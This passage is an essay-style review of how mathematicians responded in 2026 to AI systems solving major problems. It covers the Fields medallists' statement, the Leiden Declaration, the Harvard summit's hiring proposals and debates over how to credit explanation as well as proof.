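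In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, Gamburd (2026) writes that he fears mathematicians will go back to guarding their results. He is not reassured that mathematics survived competition and secrecy in the past, when Niccolò Tartaglia told Gerolamo Cardano how to solve cubic equations only under oath, and Isaac Newton sent Gottfried Leibniz his method of calculus as an anagram. Journals and academies ended this secrecy by giving credit to whoever published first, which made openness worth the risk. If companies can take a published idea and finish the work within days, publishing early no longer brings that advantage.

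Mathematics has survived secrecy before, but secrecy may still be harmful. The threat is greatest for people in the middle of a project, which early-career researchers often can't risk losing.

### Early-career researchers and their seniors

In *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem*, Ranade (2026) recalls that a student came to her office hours the day after the Navier–Stokes announcement to talk about what it meant, and said they needed "some therapy". Another said they had lost their motivation and no longer felt like putting in any effort, because the models could do everything from a prompt. Ranade thinks her own generation was lucky to have had to struggle with problems together, because that was how they came to love the work. She asks whether the next generation will have jobs and whether enough students will want to train for them.

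Bessis quotes Ashvin Swaminathan, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, who doubts that research mathematics will last as a profession outside the most elite institutions. Swaminathan doesn't expect teaching to make up for this. Fewer students come to his office hours or ask him for tutoring, and his students do very well on homework but much worse in exams. Patrick Massot, an expert in formalized mathematics, advises young people to choose less glamorous projects that companies are less likely to take over.

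Other mathematicians are more hopeful. Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, describes mathematicians' responses on blogs as generally positive and encouraging, although everyone recognises that their daily work will change. Sahai (2026) expects a need for many more people, as his title, *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, indicates. He remembers fellow students who gave up on research because the best students understood new ideas so much faster, and he expects all mathematicians to learn how that feels, because AI systems he has worked with already produce beautiful new ideas. Bessis himself predicts that brave young mathematicians will use AI to explore whole new areas at a speed that will mystify their elders.

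These anecdotes may not be typical. The optimists quoted here are all established, and Bessis has already left academia, so none of them has to find a first permanent job in the next few years. The field could flourish even if many of the people now training for it fail to find work.

### What the Fields medallists objected to

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a statement, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The winners ranged from Pierre Deligne, who won the medal in 1978, to Yu Deng, who had won it that summer, and included Hairer, Viazovska, Peter Scholze and Tao. By 16 September more than 7,200 people had signed the statement.

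The title refers to a misalignment between the goals of AI companies and those of mathematicians. Companies use famous problems as benchmarks, whereas the signatories regard solving problems as "a tool and proxy" for understanding. The signatories warn that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could destroy fertile ground. They also object to rushed announcements with poor writing and missing citations, and argue that ideas from AI will never become fully part of mathematics unless people are willing to develop them.

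The statement is evidence of what leading mathematicians think about the companies' incentives, but not of the effects of training. Its signatories make no claim about how companies train their models and do not argue that reward signals make proofs long, opaque or unoriginal. Their complaint would stand even if every AI proof were clear.

Gamburd writes that nothing in AI training favours readable proofs over unreadable ones, because the reward that matters most depends on whether a proof checker accepts the proof. This would be true of a model rewarded only for proofs that Lean accepts, but companies haven't disclosed enough to show that it is true of their models.

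Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but didn't sign the medallists' letter. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) says that some mathematicians seek understanding in order to solve problems, others solve problems in order to understand, and many fall in between. He leans towards the first group and doesn't want to tell a large share of his colleagues that their temperament is wrong. His objection matters for reform because a system that rewarded only exposition would fail people whose talent is for solving problems. Gowers has had free and early access to OpenAI's models, but the company has never paid him.

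Other critics thought mathematicians should look at themselves first. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, wrote one of the pieces in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), on the blog Proofs and Prompts. He agrees that understanding is the point of mathematics, but notes that departments count papers and judge postdocs by their publication lists. He argues that it would be strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, Pachter (2026) disputes the signatories' claim that the profession nurtures its students and ideas with great care.

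The other response came from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, one of the companies under criticism. He argues that mathematicians already use theorems they haven't fully digested, so verified machine proofs simply add to their tools. He compares the skills AI may replace to those once needed to determine longitude, which nobody misses now that satellites do it.

The comparison with navigation may fail, as Cohn (2026) explains in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, because people who lack understanding often can't work out what they need to know. They therefore can't simply ask mathematicians for an answer and ignore the reasons. A sailor always wants a position from a navigation system, but a researcher who learns that a statement is false may need to know why before choosing the next question.

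### Leiden and Harvard

The medallists' statement is short and contains no detailed proposals. The earlier *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) sets out many recommendations for mathematicians, institutions, governments and companies. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and more than 3,000 mathematicians had signed it by the end of August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

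The Leiden group expected AI to distort careers. Departments and funders might reward the use of AI for its own sake, which would disadvantage people who lack access to it or refuse to use it. Researchers might also choose questions because AI can handle them rather than because experts think they matter. The group wants authors to disclose their tools, actively look for and credit earlier work, and take full responsibility for correctness. It also suggests that professional bodies could require a person to describe the central arguments in any result that came from automated tools.

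Like Marcus, Alper and colleagues trace the companies' interest in mathematics to automatic checking, which provides "an effectively unlimited source of feedback" for training. They don't argue that training on this feedback makes proofs less insightful.

The most specific ideas about hiring come from a summit of 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry, held at Harvard on 22–23 October. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), they acknowledge that producing theorems has been the main measure of achievement for decades, much as Bessis claims. They recommend giving less weight to the first proof of a result, particularly when AI could have found the argument with little work. They would give more credit for exposition, new questions, formalization, shared resources and turning verified AI proofs into readable mathematics.

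They also want departments to value what people learn from proving something independently, even if an AI result overlaps with it. This would protect a doctoral student whose problem a company solves a month before the thesis is due. The student would lose priority but still get credit for the expertise they had gained.

Applicants could submit explanatory videos or statements about communication, and departments could temporarily accept research statements with no mention of future plans. Applicants would then no longer have to reveal their best ideas to a committee of potential competitors. For large projects, the participants suggest listing what each author did, as laboratory scientists do. They admit that many of the changes may add to the burden on faculty for a time.

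Pal and Park cite similar suggestions from two other groups. A September summit on doctoral education recommended relying less on the text of a dissertation and more on its oral defence. A working group in theoretical computer science proposed reading at most three works per applicant and asking for "chalk talks", given at a blackboard.

### Who explained it?

The economist Robin Hanson argues that a community can agree on who proved a theorem far more easily than on who explained it, an objection that applies to all these ideas. Bessis's history supports him, since the old system's fairness depended on people agreeing on what counted as a theorem. A department that starts to reward explanation may be pursuing a better goal but measuring it less reliably.

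The objection applies most directly to credit for exposition. After OpenAI's unit-distance result, nine mathematicians published a digest of the proof and Tao wrote another. A committee that wanted to reward either explanation would have to compare it with the original proof and decide how much was already clear there.

As a partial solution, the Harvard participants suggest that papers using a result should cite whatever source will help the reader most. If 14 of 20 later papers cite one digest and 6 cite the other, a committee has some evidence of which is more helpful, without having to agree on a single explainer. But once those citations affect careers, friends can trade them. Authors could also use AI to publish an exposition of every new theorem within hours, hoping to become the standard reference before anyone writes a better one.

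Departments could also give credit for refereeing, which explains little to the public but is part of digesting new results. Editors know who wrote each report, so authorship would not be in dispute, but quality would be a problem. A reward per report would encourage short reports and reports written by AI, much as a reward per paper encourages thin papers. Editors could grade the reports, but each grade would depend on one person's judgement.

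A different approach is to label some open problems as requiring analysis, so that a bare proof doesn't count as a solution. People would still disagree about whether an answer explained enough, but the person who set the problem could decide, which is simpler than getting a whole field to agree. Williams's question in First Proof worked similarly. She had excluded trivial answers in advance, so she could dismiss the ones the models gave.

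People may be tempted to misuse labels. A mathematician might label a favourite problem to stop companies from claiming it, or keep rejecting analyses until a former student produces one. Solvers could ask a model to add several pages of plausible motivation to a finished proof. Labels also don't help with problems that AI solves before anyone labels them.

Discounting results that AI can reproduce seems to avoid Hanson's objection, because a committee could test for this. The committee would give a standard model the statement of a theorem and the earlier literature, and give the author little credit if the model found a proof. This would follow the Harvard participants' advice about results that AI can obtain easily.

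But the result would depend on the date. A theorem that no model could prove in March might be routine by November, and by then the model might have learned the proof from the paper. The committee would have to keep an old model for comparison and agree on how much computing to allow. Authors could score better by choosing obscure problems that models fail on, whether or not the answers mattered. The rule could even penalize clarity, since a well-chosen definition in the statement of a theorem may give a model enough help to prove it.

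A better version would test whether the new idea helps solve other problems. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of related problems without the paper's main definition and 50% with it. The gain of 30 percentage points measures how useful the definition is, and an author would score higher by stating it clearly. Somebody other than the author would have to choose the problems, because the author would pick ones that suited the definition. As with the small verifiers in the training experiments, what helps a model may not help people.

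Lehalle proposes that authors declare two things in every paper. The first is their choice of problem and the angle from which they approach it. Pythagoras's theorem, for example, can be proved by cutting up areas or by comparing similar triangles, and each proof connects the theorem to a different part of geometry. The second is the chain of reasoning, divided into lemmas, with the assumptions each lemma uses and the other settings where it would work. Authors would point out weak links, which stop the result from being stronger, and strong links, which others could reuse.

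For the two-squares rule, a declaration might name "the norm of a product is the product of the norms" as the strong link and state that it also works with the square root of −2. Anyone can check this by trying it, and Lean could confirm it. The direct calculation has no such link. Lehalle formally defines both parts using logic and category theory, though he says he isn't an expert in these fields and asks for corrections.

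A dated declaration would also help with Hanson's objection, because it records who offered which explanation first. It wouldn't show whether the explanation is good. An author can have a model write a motive for choosing the problem that the author never considered, or can list a dozen settings where a lemma might work in the hope that one does. Journals could discourage such lists by counting only the uses that authors prove in the paper. An author's reason for choosing a problem is harder to check, since nobody else knows it.

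Hanson's objection matters less for hiring than for prizes. A prize committee has to know who contributed what, but a department mainly needs to know what an applicant understands now. The department can find that out in a chalk talk without deciding who first explained anything. Applicants could use AI to rehearse for likely questions, but an examiner can change an assumption and ask what happens to the proof. Someone who can answer many such questions has probably learned the subject.

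The main drawback is the time required. Three examiners who each spent an hour with each of 300 applicants would spend 900 hours in total, so most departments would have to make a shortlist first. If they did this by counting papers, applicants who had studied deeply and published little would never be examined at the blackboard. This is the second equilibrium in Pal and Park's example, in which medium-potential applicants have no reason to study deeply. Reading at most three works by each applicant would take longer than counting papers, but it would give those who had published little a chance of being shortlisted.
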